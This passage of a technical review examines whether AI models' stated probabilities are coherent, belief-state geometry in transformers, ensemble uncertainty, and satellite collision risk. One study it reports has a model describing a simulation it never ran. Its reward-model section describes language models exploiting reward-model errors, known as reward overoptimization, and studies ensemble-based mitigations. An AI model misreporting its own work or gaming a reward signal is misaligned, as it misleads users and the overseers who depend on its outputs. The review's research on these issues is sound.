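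p(X) = Σ p(z) p(X | z),

where the sum is over the two types. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so p(X) is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate call and compared the direct answer for X with the value that the other answers implied. The residual is the difference between the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If a model answered 0.35 directly and its other answers implied 0.307, the residual would be about 0.2.

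A residual can come from answers that change with the wording or from answers that are stable but inconsistent with each other. To separate the two, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings and used the variation between them to measure noise. If a question's average residual is further from zero than the noise can explain, the remainder is persistent incoherence.

| Model | Mean size of residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) |
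|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

(The last two columns use a smaller set of questions and give more weight to large residuals, so they can exceed the mean.)

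For GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, the direct and implied answers differ by less than two percentage points on average. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual, but GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging several answers would remove much of its incoherence. Averaging would help less with Gemini, whose residuals stay away from zero. A fixed correction wouldn't help Gemini much either, because the size and direction of its persistent residuals vary from question to question.

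All seven models did well on simple calculations when the prompt gave every number, with mean residuals of at most 0.055. They did worse when the prompt described the sources in words such as "usually" and the claim combined several smaller claims. Haiku's mean residual reached 0.80 on those questions.

Within every model, larger residuals also went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Answers with residuals above 0.5 were two to five times as far from the truth as answers with residuals below 0.1. Part of this link is automatic, since two different numbers for the same probability cannot both be right. But users can compute a residual without knowing the right answer, so they could still use it to decide which answers to check. The residual doesn't show which of the two numbers to trust. When the two disagreed strongly, the direct answer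 was usually the worse one for Gemini, while the implied answer was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek.

Potash worked alone and used small samples. The mean residuals come from 90 items and the persistent ones from only 57, so several of the intervals are wide. For example, the interval around Opus 5.5's estimate of zero persistent incoherence extends above the estimate for GPT-6.1 Sol. The three wordings differed only in the question's opening, and a fuller paraphrase might have changed the answers more.

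### One chat or separate chats

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, varied whether a model had its earlier answers in context. They wrote 30 sets of questions about future events. Ten sets paired an event with its negation, ten paired two wordings of one event, and ten repeated one question with six different thresholds. When each question went to a new chat, three models broke the axioms in more than half of the sets for almost every type of question. When the questions came in a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 3% for Gemma 4 31B.

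These rates somewhat overstate the problem. Filbry and colleagues count any difference as a violation, even 30% against 35%, and some of the paired statements are not exact opposites. One pair is "Elon Musk is removed as chief executive of Tesla before 2027" and "he still has the job on 1 January 2027". Both would be false if he resigned before then, so a coherent forecaster could give them probabilities that sum to less than 1.

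Other violations are harder to justify. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, and 80% to Russia controlling at least 75% of it, even though the second can't happen without the first. Replacing probabilities with ranges would not make these answers consistent, because lower and upper probabilities, belief functions and possibility measures all give an event at least as high a value as any event it contains. The answers would make sense only if the model had reported a lower bound for the first question and an upper bound for the second. The model also gave 50% to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election and 55% to anyone else winning. These add up to more than 100%, but both could be upper probabilities, like the earlier 0.7 and 0.6 for a claim and its negation.

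Filbry and colleagues also tested how models learn from evidence. They invented proteins, told each model how likely each protein was to produce each experimental result, and compared the model's updated probabilities with those from Bayes' theorem. In one example, only two proteins remained plausible after a measurement. They had started with equal probabilities, and the result was about 29 times as likely for the first as for the second, so the correct probabilities were 0.97 and 0.03. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.64 and 0.36 when it had to answer immediately, but gave the correct values when it could reason in writing first.

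Without written reasoning, none of the five models in this test updated accurately. By the end of the experiments, they gave the true protein on average at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal learner would have. Some harder problems have no exact formula and require a simulation. On one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a simulation it had not run and gave 0.85 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.26. When it could write and run a program, it gave 0.27. Potash found no benefit from longer reasoning, but every model in that test reasoned before answering.

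These results show that some models can apply Bayes' theorem when a prompt supplies the numbers. They are weaker evidence about whether a model's own opinions form a probability distribution, because a person with incoherent opinions can also do this calculation correctly.

### Belief states inside networks

A network might have an internal state that works like a probability distribution even if the probabilities it gives in words violate the axioms. To look for such a state, researchers need data for which they can calculate the ideal beliefs. A hidden Markov model can generate such data. It moves between hidden states and emits symbols, both with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each hidden state and update it by Bayes' theorem. This distribution is the observer's belief state.

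Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random 0 or 1 forever. A reader who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three positions probability 1/3, so the next digit is a 1 with probability 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. If the reader then sees a 1 followed by a 0, the next digit must be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability, so the probability of a 1 is still 1/2. Two belief states can therefore give the same probabilities for the next digit but different probabilities for later ones.

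Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a process with three hidden states. We can plot the ideal beliefs as points in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that the process is in one particular state. These points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers used linear regression to predict the ideal beliefs from 64 activations in the network, and the predictions reproduced the fractal. The match improved during training and held for inputs left out of the regression, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input.

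A second process emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next digit, and training scored only that prediction, so the network could have represented these states identically. Yet distances between its internal representations matched distances between the ideal belief states much better than they matched distances between next-digit predictions (the share of variation explained was 0.95 against 0.31). Finding this required combining activations from all the layers, because the last layer had lost some of the distinctions between belief states.

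These experiments are good evidence that training for prediction can produce something like Bayesian beliefs. But the networks and processes were tiny compared with a language model and its training text. The regression, like any probe, shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the network uses it.

### What "non-classical" means

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, used sequences that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. The sequences consist of ordinary symbols, and the networks run on ordinary computers. In this work, a classical belief state is a probability distribution over a finite list of hidden states, while a non-classical one is a summary of the past that cannot take this form.

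One of their processes has four symbols. The ideal summary of everything seen so far is a point in a disc, with coordinates x and z that may be negative but satisfy x² + z² ≤ 1. With the settings from the experiments, the probabilities of the next symbol are

- p(0) = (1 + 0.275z)/4 and p(1) = (1 − 0.275z)/4;
- p(2) = (1 + 0.275x)/4 and p(3) = (1 − 0.275x)/4.

The point x = −0.2, z = 0.5 gives the predictions 0.284, 0.216, 0.236 and 0.264, which are probabilities and sum to 1, although the coordinates are not probabilities. Each new symbol moves the point to where it gives the right conditional probabilities for what follows. Physicists use the same disc to describe some states of a quantum bit, which explains the word "quantum" in the title. Every point on the edge of the disc counts as a point of certainty, whereas the triangle for three hidden states has only three such points, its corners.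 A second process needs a summary that doesn't fit quantum theory either, which Riechers and colleagues call post-quantum.

Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned the ideal summaries for both processes. Similarities between pairs of these summaries explained at least 99% of the variation in the corresponding similarities inside the networks. For a classical approximation that uses only the last three symbols, the figure was between 36% and 56%. This comparison doesn't rule out a better classical description, since a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states could generate any of these sequences.

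Riechers and colleagues emphasise that the internal summary always determines ordinary probabilities for future sequences, even when it is not a distribution over hidden states. Their results therefore don't support the idea that networks contain credal sets or belief functions. But they do mean that a search inside a network for a list of hypotheses, with a probability for each, could fail even if the network predicts exactly as an ideal Bayesian would.

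### One belief state or many

A model that gives incoherent answers might still have one underlying probability function that it reports with noise. Ku and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's competence from its performance, which can depend on how a question is phrased. Alternatively, the model may have no single belief state and instead work out each answer afresh from the prompt.

If noise causes the incoherence, a model's repeated answers to a question should vary, and averaging them should remove most of the incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, and 95% of its answers were the same every time. Averaging reduced incoherence only modestly. In Potash's test, four of the seven models had persistent residuals that noise between wordings could not explain. GLM 5.3 fits the noise explanation better.

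A defender of the single function could reply that each question has its own constant error, which repetition would not reveal. The effect of irrelevant remarks is harder to explain this way. If a user's optimism changed one underlying probability function, for instance by making a rise in the stock more likely, all 14 answers would change together and remain as coherent as before. But incoherence increased, as we would expect if the remark affected each answer separately. For example, a mention of 70% might move the probabilities of an event and its negation halfway to 0.7, from 0.4 to 0.55 and from 0.6 to 0.65, so that they sum to 1.2 instead of 1.

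GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when it answered all 14 stock questions together in a single chat. Filbry and colleagues saw a similar improvement and suggest that separate chats lack "a persistent common representation". However, results from single chats are less decisive, because a model that has just given an event a probability of 0.4 can subtract to get 0.6 for its negation, whether or not it has an underlying belief about the event.

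The experiments on internal states suggest how a network could be coherent within a prompt but not between prompts. The belief states that Shai and colleagues found depend on the text the network has read so far, so a network could have a coherent belief state for each of two prompts without the two states agreeing, like the model trained on two authors who contradict each other. This is a conjecture about large language models, because the experiments used small networks and artificial data.

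For most of the models in these tests, the evidence suggests that answers from separate chats do not come from a single probability function. The evidence is less clear for the strongest models. Answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 agree almost as closely as they would if they came from a single function, and Smolin and Wilder found that one stated probability predicted most of the choices of the strongest models they tested. But many of Potash's prompts contain enough information to calculate the right answer, so a model could give matching answers by calculating correctly each time, even if it had no lasting belief.

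A better test would use events whose probabilities the prompt does not determine. Researchers could change the activations linked to one claim, then ask the model about the claim's negation in a separate chat with the same change in place. If both answers come from one belief state, raising the claim's probability by 0.2 should lower its negation's probability by 0.2. The rise and fall need not match if the model works out each answer separately.

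## What does an ensemble of neural networks represent?

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble is another possible measure of uncertainty. In a deep ensemble, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, the networks share an architecture and a training set. They differ only because each starts from different random weights and usually sees the training examples in a different random order.

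Developers can average the members' predictions into one distribution, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's, or measure how much the members disagree. Suppose three networks estimate the probability that a drug will harm a patient. For one patient they give 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and for another they all give 0.3. Both averages are 0.3, so averaging hides the networks' disagreement about the first patient.

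The interval between the lowest and highest predictions shows the difference, since it runs from 0.1 to 0.7 for the first patient and has no width for the second. So does the mutual information, the usual measure of disagreement in a deep ensemble:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_i).

Here p_i is the prediction of member i, M is the number of members, p̄ is their average prediction, and H is entropy, which for a yes/no question is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. The first term measures total uncertainty. The second is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions, which researchers treat as aleatoric uncertainty. They treat the difference, I, as epistemic uncertainty. I is 0.88 − 0.61 = 0.27 bits for the first patient and 0.88 − 0.88 = 0 bits for the second.

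One measure can change while the other stays the same. If nine members out of ten gave 0.1 and one gave 0.7, the interval would still run from 0.1 to 0.7, but the mutual information would fall to 0.12 bits. Whether the one member that differs should count for less depends on what the members represent.

### Samples from a posterior

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over its possible weights and updates it on the training data to get a posterior distribution. It predicts by averaging over the posterior. If an ensemble's members were random draws from such a posterior, a single member that disagreed with nine others would represent roughly a tenth of the posterior probability, and the mutual information would estimate how much we could learn from the outcome about which network is right. The ensemble would then be a second-order distribution, and its average would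 be an ordinary probability.

Training a few networks from random starting points does not draw samples from a posterior. Each run reduces the loss until training stops, and the share of runs that reach a given solution need not match that solution's posterior probability. Treating the ensemble as posterior samples is still attractive because it is simple, and nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) describes that posterior as high-dimensional and highly non-convex, so engineers have to approximate it.

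### Members of a credal set

We could instead treat the members as models that the evidence permits, and form a credal set from their predictions. How many members agree then doesn't matter. If one member in ten puts the probability of harm at 0.7 and the rest put it lower, the upper probability is 0.7, and a hospital that follows the maximin rule would act on that number.

Some benchmark results favour this reading. Researchers often test uncertainty measures on out-of-distribution detection, which means separating images like those in the training set from images of other kinds. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty value than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ensembles of 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10,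 a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Mutual information separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of places with an AUROC of 90.0%. A method that turns such an ensemble's predictions into an interval for each class reached 91.6%.

However, the interval depends on which networks are in the ensemble as well as on the evidence. Adding a network can widen the interval but never narrow it, even though the data have not changed. The ensemble also leaves out any model that fits the data well but is never reached by training, and Hofman and colleagues note that trained models tend to cluster near the best-fitting one. Wang and colleagues object that the networks' disagreement mainly reflects how sensitive training is to its random starting point.

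The usual score for a credal set, the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest, also discards information. For the interval from 0.1 to 0.7, the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, since the interval contains 0.5, where entropy is 1. The interval from 0.1 to 0.9 gets the same score, although it allows a wider range of probabilities.

### A way to reduce error

Averaging reduces error whatever the members represent. For squared error, and for any outcome y (1 for harm and 0 for no harm),

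(p̄ − y)² = average of (p_i − y)² − variance of the p_i.

Suppose three networks predict that a drug will harm a patient with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Their disagreement, measured as the variance of these predictions, is 0.08. If the drug harms the patient, the networks' average squared error is 0.57, and the squared error of their average prediction is 0.49. If it does not, the two errors are 0.17 and 0.09. Averaging the predictions reduces the squared error by 0.08 in both cases. Disagreement therefore always measures how much averaging helps, but it may not measure anything else.

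Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found evidence for this deflationary view in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*. On unfamiliar data, the members' diversity contributed little to the quality of the ensemble's uncertainty estimates, but it closely tracked the improvement that a single larger network would bring. Performance on unfamiliar data also depended strongly on performance on familiar data. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reported that the idea that members disagree more about unfamiliar images does not hold for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. It proposed instead that ensembles succeed because each member makes different mistakes when detecting unfamiliar images, and averaging reduces these mistakes.

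A later theory explains the link with larger networks. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies simplified networks whose inner features are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the last layer. Each network has more features than training examples and can fit every example exactly. The paper proves that the average of infinitely many such networks gives the same prediction, for every input, as a single infinitely wide network. A finite ensemble is also close to one network with the same total number of parameters.

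Since the average equals the wide network's prediction, the variance of the members' predictions is the expected squared difference between a small network's prediction and the wide one's. If the result carries over to the drug example, predictions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 suggest that a much wider network would predict about 0.3. Using the wider network would remove the disagreement without any new patient records, whereas epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be uncertainty that more data would reduce.

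If the random features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance across the members' predictions is proportional to the predictive variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model, which gives the Bayesian reading some support. Dern and colleagues argue that the features of common networks are not Gaussian, and that without this assumption the variance generally has no Bayesian interpretation. Their proofs cover only simplified networks. In an experiment with ordinary networks on housing data, the gap between an ensemble and a large network also shrank once the members could fit all the data, though less sharply than in the simplified case.

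Disagreement still carries some information about errors. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) measured the rank correlation between a five-member ensemble's disagreement and its mistakes on four text datasets, and found values from 0.06 to 0.22. These correlations are less weak than they look, because a rank correlation with a yes/no variable cannot reach 1. On the dataset where the correlation was 0.22, the ensemble was right 90.3% of the time, and a measure that ranked every mistake above every right answer would have scored only about 0.51. Overall, the evidence supports using disagreement as a rough ranking of which answers to check, but gives little reason to read 0.1 to 0.7 as the range of probabilities that the data permit.

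### Building a credal set on purpose

If random starting points are a poor source of disagreement, developers can instead train each member on a different assumption about how far the data will change after deployment, as Wang and colleagues do. In each batch of training images, a member learns only from the images on which its loss is currently highest. With five members and batches of 128, the members learn from the worst 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 images, so the last member has ordinary training. The hard images may come from groups that are rare in the training data but could be common in use. The method is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst expected loss over a set of possible data distributions. The members' lowest and highest predictions for each class then define the credal set.

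Hofman and colleagues need only one trained network. Their method, decalibration, adds a constant t to the network's score for one class, using the same t for every input, and finds the lowest and highest t at which the likelihood of the training data stays above a fraction α of its original value. A probability p for that class becomes

p eᵗ / (p eᵗ + 1 − p).

If t can range from −1 to 1, then 0.3 becomes the interval from 0.14 to 0.54.

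The table compares these methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10, using each of five other image sets as the unfamiliar data. The rows for mutual information and robust training come from Wang and colleagues, and the other two come from Hofman and colleagues.

| Method | Networks | SVHN (house numbers) | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, mutual information | 20 | 94.8% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
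| Deep ensemble, intervals | 20 | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 95.2% | 89.0% |
| Robust training, intervals | 20 | 97.4% | 92.7% | 92.5% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Decalibration, best α | 1 | 89.4% | 88.6% | 86.8% | 93.3% | 84.4% |

Robust training gives the best results and takes only about 5% longer than training an ordinary ensemble, but the assumed changes in the data may not explain the gain. When Wang and colleagues varied the smallest fraction from 0.5 to 0.9, the scores of a five-member ensemble hardly changed, even though at 0.9 the members make nearly the same assumption. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose from 95.7% to 96.4%. Some of the gain may therefore come from better networks, as we would expect from the link Abe and colleagues found between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data.

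Decalibration took 36 minutes to train, while the rival methods, which used ten networks each, took 3.5 to 8.3 hours. Developers can also apply it to a large existing model that would be impractical to retrain. Hofman and colleagues also checked whether the credal set contained the distribution of human answers on images that about 50 people had labelled. This is a more direct test than detecting unfamiliar images. When the sets were required to contain the human distribution often, decalibration met the requirement with narrower intervals than an ensemble method based on the same likelihood threshold.

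But the shifts are the same for every input, so any two inputs for which the original network predicts the same probabilities get the same credal set, even if one has a purely random outcome and the other is unlike anything in the training data. A confident mistake also gets a narrow interval, since shifts from −1 to 1 turn a probability of 0.99 into a range of only 0.97 to 0.996. In one of Hofman and colleagues' examples, a biomedical model misclassified a melanoma with high confidence, and decalibration assigned little uncertainty to the prediction.

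The choice of α also matters a great deal. At α = 0.4, the AUROC on house numbers was 30%, so the measure usually assigned less uncertainty to the unfamiliar images than to the familiar ones. This may be because the entropy score can be higher for a confident prediction than for an even one. With two classes and shifts from −5 to 5, a prediction of 0.99 becomes an interval from 0.40 to almost 1 and scores 1.00 bits, while a prediction of 0.5 scores 0.94.

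In credal Bayesian networks, the set comes from explicit assumptions. Caprio and colleagues choose several priors and several likelihoods, where a likelihood states how probable the data are for given weights. They train a Bayesian network for each pair, so three priors and two likelihoods require six networks. The networks' predictions span the credal set, though each posterior is still an approximation. Caprio and colleagues report better results than an ensemble of Bayesian networks in predicting the motion of vehicles and in controlling an artificial pancreas. In Hofman and colleagues' comparison, which used a reimplementation, the method took the longest to train and scored 90.7% on house numbers, below an ordinary ensemble.

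Caprio and colleagues also claim that a single Bayesian network cannot express epistemic uncertainty, because choosing one prior assumes perfect knowledge of the true one. This seems too strong, because a single prior can represent ignorance through how much its forecasts change with evidence, as in the example of the coin with two possible biases. But a single prior cannot represent doubt about which prior is right.

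A credal set can also come from ambiguity in the labels. In *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, Wang and Chau (2026) label an image that seven out of ten people call a cat with the set of all distributions that give "cat" a probability of at least 0.7. Their network has two output layers. One learns from the least favourable distribution in the set and the other from the most favourable, and the gap between their predictions measures uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble trained on the majority label "cat" cannot recover the disagreement, however many members it has, because that label leaves it out.

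Wang and Chau tested their method on selective prediction, in which a system declines to answer the questions for which its uncertainty is highest. The score is its accuracy on the remaining questions, averaged over all possible rates of declining. This avoids relying on out-of-distribution detection, which, they note, other researchers have criticised as an unsuitable test of epistemic uncertainty.

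| Training labels | Two output layers | Ensemble of five | Decalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, about 50 annotators each | 97.1% | 96.9% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-100 images, another network's predictions | 90.6% | 86.5% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-100 images, slightly smoothed labels | 93.4% | 93.8% | 90.7% |

The large advantage in the middle row is partly due to better predictions. When it had to answer every question, the leading method was right 77.2% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the ensemble and 71.0% for decalibration. In the other rows, a network with one extra output layer roughly matches an ensemble that takes about five times as much computation to train.

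### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train a language model to produce answers that people prefer. Since they cannot ask a person about every answer, they train a reward model to predict people's preferences, and then train the language model to raise the predicted reward. If this training goes too far, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and the predicted reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

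An ensemble might catch some of these mistakes. Suppose three reward models each give an ordinary answer a score of 0.6, but give an answer that exploits a mistake scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The exploiting answer has the higher average, 0.67. The maximin rule, applied to the ensemble's members, ranks answers by their lowest score, so it picks the ordinary answer. A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the variance of the members' scores from their average.

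Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both cautious rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure the true quality of every answer. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences. When the system generated many answers and picked the highest-scoring one, the cautious rules almost eliminated the decline in quality and improved results by up to about 70% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced the decline, and combining them with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it. These results held even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong.

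Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more guarded conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. Reward models that were equally accurate on familiar data gave very different rewards once the language model's answers had changed. Ensembles helped, and they helped more when their members differed in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, than when they differed only in their final training on preferences. But even the more varied ensembles did not stop the exploitation. For example, all the reward models gave higher scores to answers written as lists when the request was for help, so the language model learned to write lists. In the numerical example, this corresponds to changing the third score from 0.2 to 0.9. The worst score is then 0.9, so the cautious rule also picks the exploiting answer.

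Later work suggests that combining reward models can help even when nothing measures their disagreement. In *WARM* (2024), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues averaged the weights of several reward models to make one. On a summarisation task, a language model trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single unaveraged reward model. The averaged model has no separate members to compare, so the gain must come from reducing error rather than from caution about disagreement.

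### Errors that every member shares

Members trained on the same data can all learn the same falsehood. If the patient records never mention a drug's delayed side effects, all three networks might put the probability of harm at 0.05 when it is 0.6. The interval then has no width and the mutual information is 0. Networks that fit their training data exactly will also agree on a mislabelled example, because they all memorised the same wrong label.

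The spread between members can be much smaller than the error of their average, as a simple model shows. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of σ, averages zero over many cases, and has a correlation of ρ with every other member's. The expected variance between members is σ²(1 − ρ), and the variance of the average prediction's error never falls below σ²ρ, however many members we add. With σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.9, the members' predictions typically have a standard deviation of about 0.06, while their average is typically wrong by about 0.19. Developers can lower ρ by varying the data, the architecture or the pretraining, but they cannot measure it from the members' predictions alone, since a shared error doesn't change the differences between those predictions.

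Disagreement among an ensemble's members is better evidence about their accuracy than agreement is. If two members give the same patient probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, at least one is wrong by 0.3 or more, whatever the true probability is. If every member gives 0.1, they could all be right or all be wrong, and the hospital can find out only from evidence outside the ensemble, such as outcomes for similar patients.

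## When is a computed probability of harm safe to act on?

Even a correctly computed probability of harm can give too little warning, as satellite operators have known for years. When tracking data show that another object will pass close to a satellite, operators compute the probability of a collision and use it to decide whether to move the satellite. Beyond a certain point, worse tracking data make the computed probability smaller.

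### Probability dilution

The two objects pass each other so fast that operators can treat the encounter as two-dimensional. The object crosses a plane through the satellite at an unknown point, and there is a collision if this point is within R metres of the satellite's centre, where R is the combined radius of the two objects. Suppose R is 10 m and the tracking error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ in each direction. If the best estimate is a direct hit, the computed probability of a collision is

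1 − exp(−R²/2σ²).

| σ | Collision probability, estimated miss 0 m | Collision probability, estimated miss 500 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.39 | practically 0 |
| 100 m | 0.005 | 0.00000002 |
| 350 m | 0.0004 | 0.00015 |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | 0.00004 |

As the uncertainty σ grows, a total probability of 1 spreads over a larger area, while the collision zone stays the same size. With an estimated miss of 500 m, the probability of collision first rises, because more of the distribution reaches the collision zone, and then falls as the distribution thins out. Aerospace researchers call this fall "probability dilution". *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) gives the asteroid 2024 YR4 as a recent example. In such cases, the first new observations can raise the probability of impact alarmingly, and later ones usually lower it again.

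Tracking errors change the estimate of a satellite's path but not the path itself, so the satellite is no safer when noisier data lower the computed probability of collision. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) points out that this drop, called dilution, would make sense if the uncertainty were aleatory, meaning that the path itself varied randomly. For example, if a faulty thruster pushed a satellite off a collision course in a random direction, a stronger push would make it safer.

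A low alarm threshold does not solve the problem. One NASA team treats a collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Among objects heading straight for the satellite, the share this rule misses is roughly the threshold divided by the highest probability that data of a given quality can produce. With R = 10 m, the rule misses 9% of direct hits at σ = 100 m and 35% at 200 m. Above 337 m it misses all of them, because the computed probability can never exceed the threshold. Balch and colleagues say that σ is usually hundreds of metres and can reach kilometres more than a week ahead.

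### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues proved that every ordinary posterior distribution over a continuous quantity has a similar weakness. Suppose the posterior has a bounded density for almost all possible data. Then, for any α and p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a false claim A about the quantity such that, with probability at least p over the random errors in the data, the posterior gives A a probability of at least 1 − α.

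The proof uses a small region around θ. A bounded density puts little probability in a small enough region, so by additivity the rest goes to the false claim that θ is outside it. With σ = 100 m, for example, a 10 m circle around the point where the object will cross the plane gets a probability of at most 0.005, whatever the data. If that point is the satellite's centre, "no collision" is false but still gets a probability of at least 0.995.

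Balch and colleagues blame additivity, which requires any belief not assigned to "collision" to be assigned to "no collision". When the data are poor, an analyst might reasonably want to commit to neither.

The theorem shows only that some false claim has this problem. The claim in the proof depends on the unknown θ, and usually nobody would have a reason to ask about it. *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023) identifies a class of claims that are free of false confidence. With a flat prior, this class includes "the object will pass to the left of the satellite". The problem becomes serious when a small region matters in practice, as the collision zone does.

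False confidence can also be serious when the quantity of interest combines several unknowns. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, studied the ratio of two means, 0.1 and 0.01, each estimated from 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 1. The true ratio is 10. In more than 80% of simulated datasets, the posterior assigned a probability of 0.05 or less to the range from 6 to 14.

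### Leaving belief uncommitted

The proposed remedy is to require Martin–Liu validity. For every false claim and every α, the probability of getting data that make the method assign the claim a belief of 1 − α or more must be at most α. No ordinary posterior meets this condition for all claims. Using a non-additive belief function does not guarantee validity, because such a function can be almost identical to a probability distribution.

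Confidence regions meet the condition. A 99% confidence region is computed from the data by a method that captures the true value in at least 99% of repetitions. We give a belief of 0.99 to every claim that holds throughout the region, and a belief of 0 to every other claim. A false claim can get 0.99 only if the region misses the true value, which happens in at most 1% of repetitions.

For the satellite, the 99% region is a disc around the estimated crossing point with a radius of about 3σ. With an estimated miss of 500 m and σ = 100 m, the disc does not reach the collision zone, so "no collision" has a belief of 0.99. Worse data now weaken the case for safety, because at σ = 1,000 m the disc covers the zone and both "collision" and "no collision" have a belief of 0.

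We can use all confidence levels at once by computing a p-value for a collision. This p-value is a possibility measure, like those that conformal prediction produces. With the 500 m estimate, it is 0.000006 at σ = 100 m, 0.38 at 350 m and 0.89 at 1,000 m. Carpenter and colleagues warn against reading such values as probabilities. A p-value of 0.38 means only that the data cannot rule out a collision.

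This protection leads to many false alarms. Balch and colleagues would move a satellite whenever the four-standard-deviation regions around it and another object overlap, which caps the rate of collisions at 0.227%. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that acting on every overlap between such regions would cause too many false alarms. They report that there can already be hundreds of false alarms a year, while only one collision so far, in 2009, counts as a missed detection.

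### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can reply that the prior causes dilution. The standard calculation assumes that the object is equally likely to cross anywhere on an infinite plane. *Space Oddity?* (Elkantassi and Davison, 2021) notes that this implies a prior belief that the object is infinitely far away. Poor data leave the posterior close to the prior, so the probability of a collision falls towards 0. If an operator had other grounds for a prior collision probability of 0.01, useless tracking data would leave it at 0.01.

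This is only a partial answer, because realistic priors also make collisions rare. Carpenter and colleagues restricted the prior to the zone that operators screen for close approaches, and this usually changed the result very little. The collision zone is often only about a millionth of that area.

A better reply is that the collision probability and Balch and colleagues' error rate measure different things. If crossing points really are spread evenly, about 1 in 20,000 encounters with an estimated miss of 0 m and σ = 1,000 m ends in a collision, which matches the posterior. Balch and colleagues instead measure how often the alarm would fail to sound in encounters that do end in a collision. With poor data, no method can catch nearly all collisions without many false alarms.

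Carpenter and colleagues compared the two approaches on hit and miss versions of 19,317 recorded encounters and found that p-values separated hits from misses better than collision probabilities did. However, they made the misses by moving the recorded encounters part of the way towards a collision. If misses were spread evenly, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that ranking encounters by collision probability would give the fewest false alarms for any given share of missed collisions.

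The Bayesian can also blame a threshold that ignores costs. Suppose moving the satellite costs 1 and always prevents a collision, which would cost 10,000. Under Elkantassi and Davison's formula, the operator should move the satellite if the probability of a collision is at least 0.0001. If a collision would cost 1,000,000, the threshold falls to 0.000001, and a probability of 0.00005 is more than enough to justify moving.

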